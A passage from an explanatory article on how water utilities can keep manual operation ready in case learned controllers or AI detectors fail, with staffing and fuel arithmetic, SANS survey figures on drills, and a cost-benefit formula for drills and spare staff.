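The utility's five technicians provide 40 staff-hours a day, and their ordinary work takes 28. Suppose the whole control system has failed and two pumping stations need someone present day and night, which adds 48 staff-hours a day. If each technician can safely work 12 hours of overtime in total, the reserve is 60 hours and lasts $60/(76-40) \approx 1.7$ days, or 40 hours. If the utility postpones all the ordinary work, the reserve lasts $60/(48-40) = 7.5$ days. The limit is set by whichever resource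 runs out first, and that may be fuel, since a generator with 600 litres that burns 20 litres an hour stops after 30 hours.

If the utility withdraws only the detector, staff don't need to work overtime as long as nothing else goes wrong. A single figure for "manual operation" would hide the differences between components, so the utility should measure separately how many hours it can sustain manual operation after losing each one.

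Drills also have to include the people who would run the service by hand. Security leaders surveyed by SANS said their tabletop exercises required IT security staff 83% of the time, but plant managers and frontline engineers and operators only 58%. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* (2025) reports that organisations that considered themselves fully prepared were 66% more likely to include field technicians, though this does not show that including technicians made them better prepared. A drill without technicians still cannot measure how well they work by hand.

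### The cost of staying ready

The main objection to keeping a fallback ready is its cost. A company may have bought a learned controller partly to employ fewer people, and keeping those people for emergencies would cancel the saving. Other companies never had enough staff. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a third of organisations in the SANS survey were deploying AI or automation to make up for potential shortages. Drills also carry risks. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that recommendations like the coalition's are good advice but often don't account for old equipment that operators cannot easily replace, isolate or take offline without disrupting essential services.

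Advocates of fallbacks reply that outages cost more. Unplanned downtime cost an average of $288,563 an hour in a survey of more than 1,600 leaders by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks (Help Net Security, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026). The respondents came from large operators, so a small water company would probably lose much less.

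A rough calculation shows when the reply holds. If readiness costs $C$ a year, an outage has probability $p$ each year and each hour of it costs $c$, the preparation pays for itself when it shortens an outage by more than

$$h = \frac{C}{p\,c} \text{ hours}.$$

In the 2026 SANS survey, 34% of respondents had an incident in the past year and 72% of incidents caused downtime, which suggests that the yearly probability of an outage, $p$, is about 0.245. Suppose an hour of downtime costs the utility $20,000. Four day-long drills a year for five technicians, at $60 an hour each, cost $9,600 and pay for themselves if they shorten an outage by two hours. Two extra technicians, at a total of $160,000 a year, would have to shorten an outage by 33 hours to break even, about twice the 16.2-hour average downtime that Honeywell found when it asked 603 leaders about their most significant incidents. If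 downtime cost $288,563 an hour, they would need to save only 2.3 hours.

Drills are therefore easy to justify even for a small utility, while spare staff may make financial sense only for a large operator or for several utilities that share them. The calculation leaves out illness and other harm to the public, which would strengthen the case for both. It also assumes that drills shorten outages, and the evidence for that is limited. In the SANS survey, 46% of organisations that tested their plans every year, with industrial systems fully included, expected to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Respondents were predicting their recovery times, and well-run organisations may both test more and recover faster.

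Strand's objection applies mainly to components that control equipment. A utility can withdraw an advisory detector for a shift without taking any pumps offline, and can practise this while its oldest equipment is still running. For a learned controller, the utility would have to keep the conventional controller in working order, as the Simplex design requires, and let it run the pumps regularly. If the utility cannot afford that, it can use the learned model only to recommend pump schedules and let the conventional controller run the pumps.
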